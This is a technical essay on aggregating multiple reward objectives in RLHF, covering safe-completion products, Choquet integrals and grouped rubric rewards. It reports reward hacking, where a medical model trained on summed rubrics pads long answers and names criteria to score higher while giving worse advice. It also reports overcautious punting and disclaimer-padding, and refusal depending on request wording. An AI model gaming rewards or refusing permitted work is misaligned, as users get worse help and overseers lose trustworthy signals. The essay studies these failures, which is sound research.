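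Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute the collapse in helpfulness under the curvature-only reward to "punting", in which the model avoids answering. The collapse is strange because an extra point of harmlessness never adds more to this reward than to the baseline, so one would expect this reward to encourage less evasion. An unstable training run is a plausible explanation. The reported standard errors, about 0.01, are roughly what 2,000 test comparisons alone would produce, so they probably don't include variation between training runs.

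The baseline also had serious problems. When asked for hot dog toppings, it named none, added a smiley face and warned that it was not a doctor. Such additions had evidently earned high scores from the reward models. The transformed reward gives less credit for making an already harmless answer look even safer, which may be why the new model wrote fewer disclaimers. Reducing disclaimers is useful, but it is a different benefit from reaching a trade-off that weighted sums miss.

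The main comparison was with a single weighted sum that gave both objectives equal weight. Other weights might have done as well as the Inada transformation, because the convexity argument implies that some weighted-sum policy could match the Inada policy's average scores without moving further from the reference model. To show that transforming the scores helps, an experiment would need to compare it with a range of weights and count how many individual responses were acceptable on both objectives. It would also need larger models, as the researchers acknowledge.

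### Safe-completions multiply the scores

OpenAI introduced safe-completions in August 2025 and used them to train GPT-5. Its earlier safety training had taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, so their answers depended too much on how a request was worded. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a question about firing pyrotechnics sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

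Safe-completion training judges the response instead. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes, a safety reward model gives each response a score s between 0 and 1. Full compliance with the content policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between. A second reward model gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h · s

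Helpfulness here has a broad meaning. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Without this second route, the product would give almost no guidance on malicious requests, as these invented scores show:

| Response to a malicious request | Safety | Direct help | Either kind of help | h · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
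| Bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If h measured only direct help, all three responses would get zero. Training would have no reason to prefer either refusal to the instructions.

The product h · s makes the value of helpfulness depend on safety. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 · s to the reward, which is nothing in a severely unsafe response. When all scores are positive, the ranking of responses doesn't reveal this interaction, because ln(h · s) = ln h + ln s and the sum of the logarithms gives the same ranking. But RLHF averages rewards, so the size of the gaps between rewards matters too. A rare response with a safety score of 0 lowers the average product slightly, but it would lower the average logarithm to minus infinity.

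For the same reason, it matters that safe-completions multiply the scores of each response before averaging. Over many responses,

average of (h · s) = average h × average s + covariance of h and s

A model that gives dangerous instructions half the time (h = 1, s = 0) and useless refusals the other half (h = 0, s = 1) averages 0.5 on both objectives. The product of these averages is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so the average reward, which is their sum, is 0. The covariance term rewards a model for being helpful and safe in the same response.

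### OpenAI's comparisons

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. It then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. Automatic graders judged whether each response was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale, which gives a hard refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3, because safe-completion training rewards replacing refusals with advice or alternatives.

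Human reviewers preferred the new approach as well. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's content policy:

| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses judged safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The first two columns compare the controlled versions, and the last two compare the released models. Reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to 33% fewer responses in the controlled comparison and 50% fewer in the released-model comparison.

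GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on automatically graded safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its failures were also usually milder. On 620 prompts about potentially dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

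Even the controlled experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers, which taught it to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with redirection, and its reward gave credit for indirect help. The comparison model was rewarded for complying or refusing correctly, not with a weighted sum of the same h and s. The paper doesn't report a direct test, such as training on 0.5h + 0.5s with everything else unchanged. The results show that a large developer trained a successful model on a multiplicative reward, but they don't show that multiplying was necessary.

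### The product and the minimum

The product h · s comes from the same kind of capacity as a Choquet integral, though it isn't one itself. Suppose a response deserves full reward if it is both helpful and safe, and none otherwise. The capacity is then 0 for helpfulness alone, 0 for safety alone and 1 for both, so all the Möbius mass is on the pair. This determines the reward when every score is 0 or 1, as in a rubric that requires two criteria to be met together, but not when scores fall in between, such as 0.6 on both.

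In its Möbius form, the Choquet integral multiplies the mass of each set by the lowest score in it. The multilinear extension uses the product of those scores instead:

Σ_G m(G) · ∏{xᵢ : i in G}

For the "both required" capacity, the Choquet integral gives min(h, s) and the multilinear extension gives h · s. They agree whenever at least one of the scores is 0 or 1 and differ everywhere else:

| Helpfulness, safety | Minimum | Product |
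|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The minimum strongly prefers the balanced response in the last row to the one above it, while the product rates them equally.

The difference between the Choquet integral and the multilinear extension can be understood through random pass marks. If two objectives share a pass mark drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that both pass is the lower of their scores. If each has its own independent mark, the chance is the product of their scores. For any capacity, the Choquet integral is the average capacity of the set of objectives that pass when the mark is shared, and the multilinear extension is the average when the marks are independent.

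The choice can change which response ranks first. With the full capacity from the phone example, B had the highest Choquet total. If we divide the scores by 10, apply the multilinear formula and multiply the result by 10, the totals are 4.45 for A, 4.55 for B and 4.69 for C, so C, the near-refusal, ranks first. B's total drops most because its helpfulness and harmlessness are both 0.5, and their product is 0.25. Even after choosing all the weights on groups, a developer still has to choose how to treat partial scores.

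The minimum requires a common scale, but the product does not, because multiplying every safety score by 0.8 would multiply every reward by 0.8 and leave the ranking unchanged. The product does require a meaningful zero. OpenAI's safety score has one, because 0 stands for a severe or definite violation. Multiplication is therefore a more natural choice for safe-completions than for the Bradley-Terry reward models in the Inada experiment.

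### Training on a nonlinear reward

A reward can rank responses sensibly and still be difficult to train on. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) write that fixed nonlinear rules in deep reinforcement learning "often suffer from severe gradient variance" and unstable optimisation. Their solution, developed for robot control, is to adjust the curvature of a smooth Tchebycheff rule during training.

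The evidence from language models is less discouraging. In Williams's experiments, PPO trained GPT-2-medium on the minimum, the median and the geometric mean about as well as on a weighted sum. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a product of rewards. In ordinary RLHF, the algorithm receives one number for each complete response, whichever rule combines the rewards. It can still have difficulty learning if the rule gives nearly all the sampled responses the same reward, as a product does when all of them are severely unsafe.

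In Lu and Jiang's experiments, improvement on easy objectives harmed harder ones, a pattern they call cross-objective interference. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it affected the weighted sum but not the smooth Tchebycheff rule, so the nonlinear rule isn't always harder to train. Their reweighting method also helped on MBPP, a set of programming problems, where it reduced the gap between the best and final pass rates from 0.141 to 0.090.

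Their covariance rule also suggests how a product behaves in training. Suppose that helpfulness and safety vary independently across the model's responses. Then

Cov(h, h · s) = average s × Var(h)

Cov(s, h · s) = average h × Var(s)

A small training step on the product has the same first-order effect on the two averages as a step on a weighted sum in which helpfulness is weighted by the average safety score, and safety by the average helpfulness score. If a model averages 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, helpfulness gets three times the weight of safety, and the weights even out as helpfulness catches up. If both averages are low, both weights are small and training is slow. This assumes the two scores are independent, which they probably aren't on dual-use prompts, because more detail makes an answer both more helpful and less safe. The real effect on those prompts will be more complicated.

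Another possible difficulty, from Lu and Jiang's analysis of convergence, is that training can stall when even the best response has a low combined score. Multiplying the scores makes this more likely, because a response that scores 0.6 on each of two objectives gets a reward of only 0.36. Developers could offset this by rescaling the reward. Their experiments don't directly test either effect on a product reward.

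Other problems arise only when developers aggregate averages. *Breaking The Bias Barrier In Concave Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that errors in the estimated averages then bias the training signal.

Suppose the goal is to raise the lower of two averages. Harmlessness averages 5.5 and helpfulness averages 5, but small samples estimate helpfulness as 4 or 6 with equal probability. Every update should raise helpfulness, but half will try to raise harmlessness instead. More updates from samples of the same size won't remove this bias. Per-response aggregation avoids it by computing each response's combined reward exactly before averaging.

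*Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty* (2012) warns that Choquet integrals can make sequential decisions inconsistent over time, which complicates their use in long conversations. Suppose the reward is the lower of total helpfulness and total harmlessness, and the first turn of a conversation scored 6 and 2. A second turn that scores 2 and 6 brings both totals to 8, for a reward of 8. One that scores 5 and 5 brings the totals to 11 and 7, for a reward of only 7. But a model that considered only the second turn would choose 5 and 5, because its lower score is 5 rather than 2. Scoring the whole conversation at the end avoids the inconsistency, but gives the model less guidance about individual turns.

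PPO may also lose information when developers combine the objectives early. It works with advantages, which measure how much better an action did than expected, and it limits how far one update can change an action's probability. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally weighted objectives, whose advantages are +1 and −0.9. The combined advantage is +0.05, so if the action's probability has already risen past the limit, PPO makes no further change. Applying the limit to each objective separately blocks the positive push but keeps the negative one, at its weighted strength of 0.45.

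In their control tasks, combining the objectives before applying the limit cancelled up to 50–65% of the total size of the advantages, and combining them afterward gave better results. The hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the trained policies dominate, rose from 1.50 to 3.76 (in units of 100,000) on a simulated humanoid, but only from 1.23 to 1.30 on a simpler hopping robot. Some of the cancellation is legitimate, since an action that helps one objective and hurts another equally has no net benefit. In the example above, applying the limits separately even discourages an action that is slightly good overall. All these experiments used linear weights, so they show that a weighted sum can underperform for reasons unrelated to the shape of the frontier.

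A Choquet reward computed for each response would also reach PPO as a single number. But the positive form of a 2-additive Choquet integral is a weighted sum of individual scores, minimums and maximums. Developers could compute a separate advantage for each term and combine the advantages after applying PPO's limit, as Ambadkar and colleagues do with ordinary objectives. With three objectives, the capacity in the phone example would need six terms.

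## Rubric rewards that require criteria to be met together

Many developers now score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. A judge, which is itself a language model, marks each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The developer usually gives each criterion a weight and adds up the marks:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

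Each criterion in a rubric acts as one objective, and a single prompt may have thirty criteria. Criteria that describe faults get negative weights, and a common version of the scoring formula sets any negative total to 0. Some developers now give credit only when a response meets several criteria together, which makes those criteria complements.

### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a summed rubric can go wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then measured coverage, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

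Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs they clearly decided.

A weighted sum gives a criterion the same credit however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as the correct decision about whether a baby needs urgent care, and the reminder is much easier to produce. A model can therefore make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

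### Credit for whole groups

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its members' combined weight only if the response meets all of them:

R = Σₖ Wₖ · ∏{sᵢ : i in group k}

The group weights Wₖ add up to 1. A mark of 1 on a fault now means that the response avoids it. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause naming a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

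Suppose a model meets each criterion in a group independently with some probability. A small increase in one of these probabilities raises the expected reward by the size of the increase, times the group's weight, times the probability of meeting all the other criteria. Improving on one criterion therefore adds little reward unless the model is already likely to meet all the others. In a group of four, the probability of meeting the other three is 0.73 if each has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.03 if each has a probability of 0.3.

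The researchers checked these incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
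| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removes most of the credit for naming things, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. But deleting the key advice lowers each reward only slightly, possibly because many answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose.

### What grouping changed in training

These are the results after training, averaged over three runs for each reward:

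| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

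Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the summed model's responses by 42% recovered almost none. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, scoring 29.5 with the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

The test with new weights checked whether a better weighted sum would have been enough. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the list, and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria then had about 38% of the positive weight, so a response could miss all of them and still earn the other 62%. A stricter test would give each critical criterion more weight than all the ordinary ones combined.

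Partial credit and a single overall mark did about as well as strict grouping, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. The summed reward also improved, to 34.2, when the researchers gave every rubric an extra criterion for whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. This gain was nearly as large as the one from grouping. The new criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria measure, so the comparison favors it, but an incomplete rubric probably caused some of the damage.

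A KL penalty with β = 0.01 widened the gap between the rewards. ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. At β = 0.04, both models stayed close to the untrained model.

ProRubric still adds the groups together, so completing an easy group can make up for failing an important one. A model trained with ProRubric and no KL penalty wrote responses averaging 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether it was better than the untrained model. The harm from summing also depends on the task. In creative and practical writing, the summed reward still raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, compared with 24.3 for ProRubric.

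### Essential criteria and prerequisites

A gate singles out the criteria that a response must meet before the others count, whereas a group treats all its members alike. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each criterion essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum, but it falls to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but below 1.

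They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which answers questions about images, and compared this reward with one that checks only the final answer. The average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7 with one training set, from 76.4 to 78.1 with another and from 77.4 to 78.2 with a third. Besides the gate, the two rewards differ in what they check and how they score it, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed.

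GEAR, which Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, developed, handles criteria that make sense only if a response meets another one first. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should shrink if the evidence is wrong. Before training, a language model draws a graph of these dependencies for each rubric. If a response fails a prerequisite, the dependent criterion keeps a fraction λ of its mark: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without it. The judge's marks p can lie between 0 and 1, so GEAR computes an adjusted mark

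qᵢ = pᵢ · ∏ⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) · λⱼᵢ]

where j runs over the prerequisites of i, and then takes the weighted sum of the adjusted marks. A criterion marked 0.9 whose strong prerequisite is marked 0.5 ends up with 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54.

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a sum and with a hard gate on the same graph. The table gives average scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

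| Model | Sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The score depends on which criteria are linked. On the medical benchmark, the real graph scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the sum and 55.8 for a randomly rewired graph. GEAR also removed 96.5% of the credit that leaked to criteria with unmet prerequisites, but it removed some deserved credit too. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, compared with 23% for the hard gate.

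Lv and colleagues suggest that noisy marks explain the hard gate's poor results, which is plausible because one wrong mark can cancel the credit for everything that depends on it. Yu and colleagues measured how errors build up. With about three criteria per response, their judge got 95.0% of individual criteria right, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses. In the medical experiment, the judge gave one verdict for each group, which may have limited this problem.

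GEAR's benchmark scores are rubric scores, and in the medical experiment rubric scores rose while the answers got worse. A blind human comparison of 250 pairs is therefore important evidence. People preferred GEAR's responses to the summed model's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

### These rules as Choquet integrals

The product and the minimum agree when every mark is 0 or 1, so the reward for whole groups is then

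Σₖ Wₖ · min{sᵢ : i in group k}

This is the Möbius form of a Choquet integral, with a Möbius mass (joint weight) of Wₖ on each group and zero on every other set. The masses are non-negative and sum to 1, so the capacity is valid. Most groups contain more than two criteria, so a 2-additive capacity couldn't express this reward.

For the gate, let E be the set of essential criteria and W_E their total weight. Multiplying out gives

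∏{sₑ : e in E} · Σ wᵢsᵢ = W_E · min{sₑ : e in E} + Σⱼ wⱼ · min{sᵢ : i in E or i = j}

where j runs over the additional criteria. The essential set has mass W_E, and each additional criterion's weight sits on the essential set plus that criterion. Suppose urgent care is essential with weight 0.6, and advice on fluids is additional with weight 0.4. Urgent care alone earns 0.6, both earn 1, and fluids alone earn nothing.

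For a criterion i with one prerequisite j, GEAR sets the adjusted mark to λpᵢ + (1 − λ)pᵢpⱼ, so a share λ of the weight depends on i alone and the rest depends on i and j together.

A developer can get a similar effect by rewriting the criteria. If "uses the evidence well" becomes "states the evidence correctly and uses it well", the new mark requires both, and a weighted sum of such marks is a Choquet integral of the original ones. When Lv and colleagues used an ordinary weighted sum with criteria rewritten this way, the average score over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the improvement that GEAR achieved with a score of 73.3.

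The match with a Choquet integral breaks down in several situations:

- **Partial marks.** The product and the minimum no longer agree, so GEAR's reward differs from the Choquet integral with the same masses. Yu and colleagues' gate also jumps. In the urgent-care example, marks of 0.5 for urgent care and 1 for fluids earn 0.7, but lowering the urgent-care mark to 0.49 reduces the reward to 0. The Choquet integral would only fall from 0.5 to 0.49.
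- **Rescaling within a batch.** Yu and colleagues stretch the marks for each criterion across the responses to a prompt before applying the gate. If a response scores 0.92 on two essential criteria and all the others score 0.98, both of its marks can become 0.5 and its reward 0. If every response scored 0.92, all would get full marks. No Choquet integral of a response's own scores can do this.
- **Clipping.** Take one good quality with weight 1 and one fault with weight −1. Once negative totals become 0, only a response with the quality and without the fault earns anything. The supposed sum is now a strict requirement for both. The medical rubrics had almost entirely positive weights, so clipping mattered little there.
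- **Graph inference.** GEAR allows penalties that apply only in some contexts, such as a missing caution in an answer that gives medical advice. Meeting the condition "gives medical advice" can then lower the reward, which no capacity permits. GEAR's formula is also approximate when a criterion's prerequisites depend on each other, so the masses it implies can differ from those of the exact graph.

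The judge in the medical experiment also assessed directly whether a response met a whole group of criteria, so its verdict may differ from the product of the marks it would have given each criterion separately.

### Weighted sums can already reach every 0/1 pattern

When each criterion is marked 0 or 1, grouping criteria can't make any new Pareto-optimal pattern reachable for a single prompt, because a weighted sum can already reach them all. If all the weight is divided equally among the criteria that a Pareto-optimal response meets, that response scores 1, the maximum. Another response can score 1 only if it meets all the same criteria. If it also met another criterion, it would be better on that one and no worse on the rest, so the first response wouldn't be Pareto-optimal. Only responses with an identical pattern can therefore tie with it.

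If M is empty, no available response meets any criterion, so they all tie. Adding very small weights for the criteria outside M doesn't change the winner, so the response is supported under the stricter definition too. The patterns are corners of a cube, so none lies in the convex hull of the others.

When criteria can receive half marks, weighted sums can again miss Pareto-optimal responses. Suppose four responses have marks of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The last is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it because the first three average 2/3 on every criterion. Ranking responses by their minimum mark does select it, while Yu and colleagues' gate, with all three criteria essential, gives all four responses 0.

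For 0/1 marks, any advantage of grouping must come from how it scores the whole set of responses under weights that the developer fixed in advance. Suppose a user asks two legal questions, and the rubric checks the conclusion and the supporting statute for each:

| Response | Conclusion 1 | Statute 1 | Conclusion 2 | Statute 2 | Reward for complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
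| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q each answer one question properly, while R and S answer neither. All four are Pareto-optimal, and each scores highest under some weighted sum. But for any weights that add up to 1, the scores of P and Q sum to 1, and so do those of R and S, so no weighted sum can rank both P and Q above both R and S. GRPO reinforces every response that scores above the group's average. With equal weights, all four tie and the model learns nothing from them, whereas the grouped reward reinforces P and Q.

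The medical results are also evidence against reach as the explanation, because a trade-off that sums can't reach cannot account for them. Coverage is a summed score, so ideal training on a sum should do best on it, but ProRubric scored 35.0 and the sum scored 32.1. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the sum was slightly ahead, at 55.8 to 55.3. Imperfect training and differences between judges can explain this pattern.

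Fixed weights can also misrank responses for reasons unrelated to complementarity. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give continuous marks. Even with equal weights, a criterion has more influence than others if the judge separates good from bad responses by a wider margin on it. On one dataset, equal weights ranked 99% of pairs correctly when this imbalance favoured the better response, but only 86% when it favoured the worse one.

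In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead treat marks like exam answers, as evidence of one underlying quality. Two responses with the same total can then get different rewards, depending on how hard the criteria they met were and how well those criteria separate good responses from bad. The method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over a summed reward. But it measures how much a criterion reveals about quality, which may differ from how valuable it is to meet that criterion.

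### Overlapping criteria

Grouping addresses criteria that are worth more together, but rubrics can also contain substitutes. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), several criteria reward the same recommendation, so a response earns credit for it repeatedly.

In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues try to prevent such double-counting by using the correlations between rewards. Their method first applies covariance sphering, or whitening, which makes the rewards uncorrelated and equal in spread. It then combines them with either Nash welfare, a product-based rule, or SoftMin, a smooth rule that *RVPO* (2026) describes as lying between the average and the minimum. On mathematics problems, GEOMA improved average accuracy by 1.5% over *GDPO*, which normalises each reward separately, and was 1.5 times as token-efficient.

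Suppose three rewards have equal spread and equal weights, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent. Adding them after symmetric whitening gives each of the first two a weight of 1/√1.9, or about 0.73, and leaves the third with a weight of 1. The correlated pair's combined weight falls from 2 to 1.45. The result is still a weighted sum, so meeting one criterion of the pair doesn't change how much meeting the other adds to the total.

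If either of two criteria is enough, the reward for the pair is max(s₁, s₂), which has a Möbius mass of −1 on the pair. Marichal's distinction between correlation and substitutability applies to rubrics too:

| Two criteria | How their marks vary | Value of either alone | Value of both | Möbius mass of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid data file; all required fields present | Nearly always together | 0 | 1 | +1 |
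| Gives the clinic's phone number; links to its booking page | Independently | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The user needs both file criteria but only one of the contact criteria, yet whitening would reduce the weight of only the file criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) likewise warns against calling criteria redundant just because one is a prerequisite for the other.

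*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.45 between every pair of its five criteria across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. The analysis still found that all five were needed to decide whether to accept the work.

Comparing the text of criteria gets closer to their meaning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves criteria out of the reward during training, and can drop similarly worded ones as a block. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 20% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears 0.8% of the time when they are dropped independently and 20% of the time when they are dropped as a block. But repetition can be informative. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses several models with different roles to write the criteria and removes only exact duplicates, because agreement between roles may show that a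 requirement is important.

The developer therefore has to know what the weights were meant to express. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point about whitening, which is appropriate if the weights apply to the uncorrelated parts of the rewards. If a developer has already given two similar criteria small weights because they overlap, whitening discounts them again. If every sampled response meets both criteria or neither, a rule that requires both gives the same rewards as a rule that accepts either, so someone has to judge what a response that met only one would be worth.

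## Fitting a Choquet reward to human comparisons

Until now, someone has always chosen the capacity by hand. A developer could instead fit it to human comparisons, each consisting of two responses, their scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and the rater's overall preference. The calculation is a small extension of logistic regression. Collecting responses that determine the whole capacity and putting the scores on a common scale are harder.

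### Logistic regression with a capacity

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning monotone nonlinear models using the Choquet integral*, replaced the sum with a Choquet integral and called the result choquistic regression:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ[Ch(x) − β]))

The threshold β is the total at which yes and no are equally likely, and γ sets how sharply the probability changes around it. A comparison doesn't need a threshold, because β cancels when one total is subtracted from another. Putting Choquet totals into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

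P(raters prefer the first response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ[Ch(x) − Ch(x′)]))

where x and x′ are the score vectors of the two responses. In the phone example, B (general advice) has a total of 5.35 and A (full instructions) has 4.50. The model predicts that 70% of raters prefer B if γ is 1, and 93% if γ is 3.

The Möbius form turns this into an ordinary logistic regression with more inputs. For each group of objectives G, let d(G) be the lowest score in G for the first response minus the lowest score in G for the second. Multiply each Möbius mass by γ and call the product M(G). Then

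γ[Ch(x) − Ch(x′)] = Σ_G M(G) · d(G)

For B against A, the inputs are −4 for helpfulness, 4 for harmlessness, −1 for honesty, −2 for the pair of helpfulness and honesty, and 4 for each of the other three groups.

The fit minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−Σ M(G) · d(G))) over the comparisons, with the preferred response first in each. The function log(1 + e^(−z)) is convex, and here z is linear in the unknowns, so the whole sum is convex. The requirement that adding an objective never lowers the capacity is linear too. For helpfulness, it says that

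M(H) ≥ 0,  M(H) + M(HS) ≥ 0,  M(H) + M(HT) ≥ 0,  M(H) + M(HS) + M(HT) + M(HST) ≥ 0

The fitting problem is convex in the M values, each of which is a mass multiplied by γ, so any local optimum is also a global one. After the fit, the M values add up to γ, and dividing them by γ gives the masses. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues describe their problem as convex in the masses and γ together, but it contains the product of the two, so strictly it is convex only after merging them.

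To prevent overfitting, the fitting objective penalises the sum of the absolute values of the masses. Because the masses add up to 1, this sum equals 1 plus twice the total size of the negative masses. The penalty therefore discourages substitutability and has no effect on complementarity. A developer who wants to discourage both would have to penalise the masses on pairs and larger groups separately.

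### Prediction errors on existing data

The 2012 experiments used nine public data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. This table shows the percentage of wrong predictions after training on 80% of each data set, averaged over 100 random splits. The last column shows the results when only groups up to a certain size can have a mass, with that size chosen by testing on held-out parts of the training data.

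| Data set | Items | Inputs | Logistic regression | Full capacity | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 120 | 8 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 14.2 |
| Computer performance | 209 | 6 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 286 | 7 | 27.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Car fuel consumption | 392 | 7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Employee selection | 488 | 4 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Mammography | 961 | 5 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
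| Job applicants | 1,000 | 4 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.1 |
| Lecturer evaluation | 1,000 | 4 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 6 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The limited capacity beats logistic regression on every data set, but usually by less than three percentage points. The largest gain is on car evaluation, whose labels come from a hierarchy of rules about price, comfort and safety, and so involve strong interactions. The full capacity is less reliable. When trained on only 20% of the data, it made more errors than logistic regression on five of the nine data sets, while the limited capacity made fewer on eight. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues also appear to have tuned the penalty strength for each data set, an advantage that plain logistic regression didn't have.

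A second study, *Preference Learning using the Choquet Integral* by Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and Hüllermeier, comes closer to learning from comparisons. They turned ordered labels such as "bad" and "good" into pairs in which one item should rank above the other. Instead of using the logistic formula, they looked for the capacity that separates these pairs by the widest margin. The Choquet integral ranked more pairs correctly than a weighted sum on 13 of 15 data sets.

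Seven of those wins came from one industrial dyeing process, measured for seven colours. Of the other eight data sets, the Choquet integral won on six and lost on employee selection (94.2% of pairs correct against 95.0%) and lecturer evaluation (86.1% against 87.1%). Those two data sets are among the closest to RLHF, because both contain people's overall judgements of something scored on several qualities. The classification study found a clear gain on the same lecturer data, so the evidence on human judgements is mixed.

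Limiting the capacity to interactions between pairs of criteria often reduced accuracy only slightly. On car evaluation, the weighted sum ranked 89.8% of pairs correctly, a 2-additive capacity 94.1% and a full capacity 97.7%. On concrete strength, the 2-additive capacity did best, with 91.5% against 90.5% for the full one.

### How many values to learn

The number of free values, 2ⁿ − 2 for a general capacity and n(n + 1)/2 − 1 for a 2-additive one, hardly matters for three objectives but is decisive for a rubric with thirty criteria:

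| Objectives | Weighted sum | 2-additive | General | Constraints on a general capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 | 5,120 |
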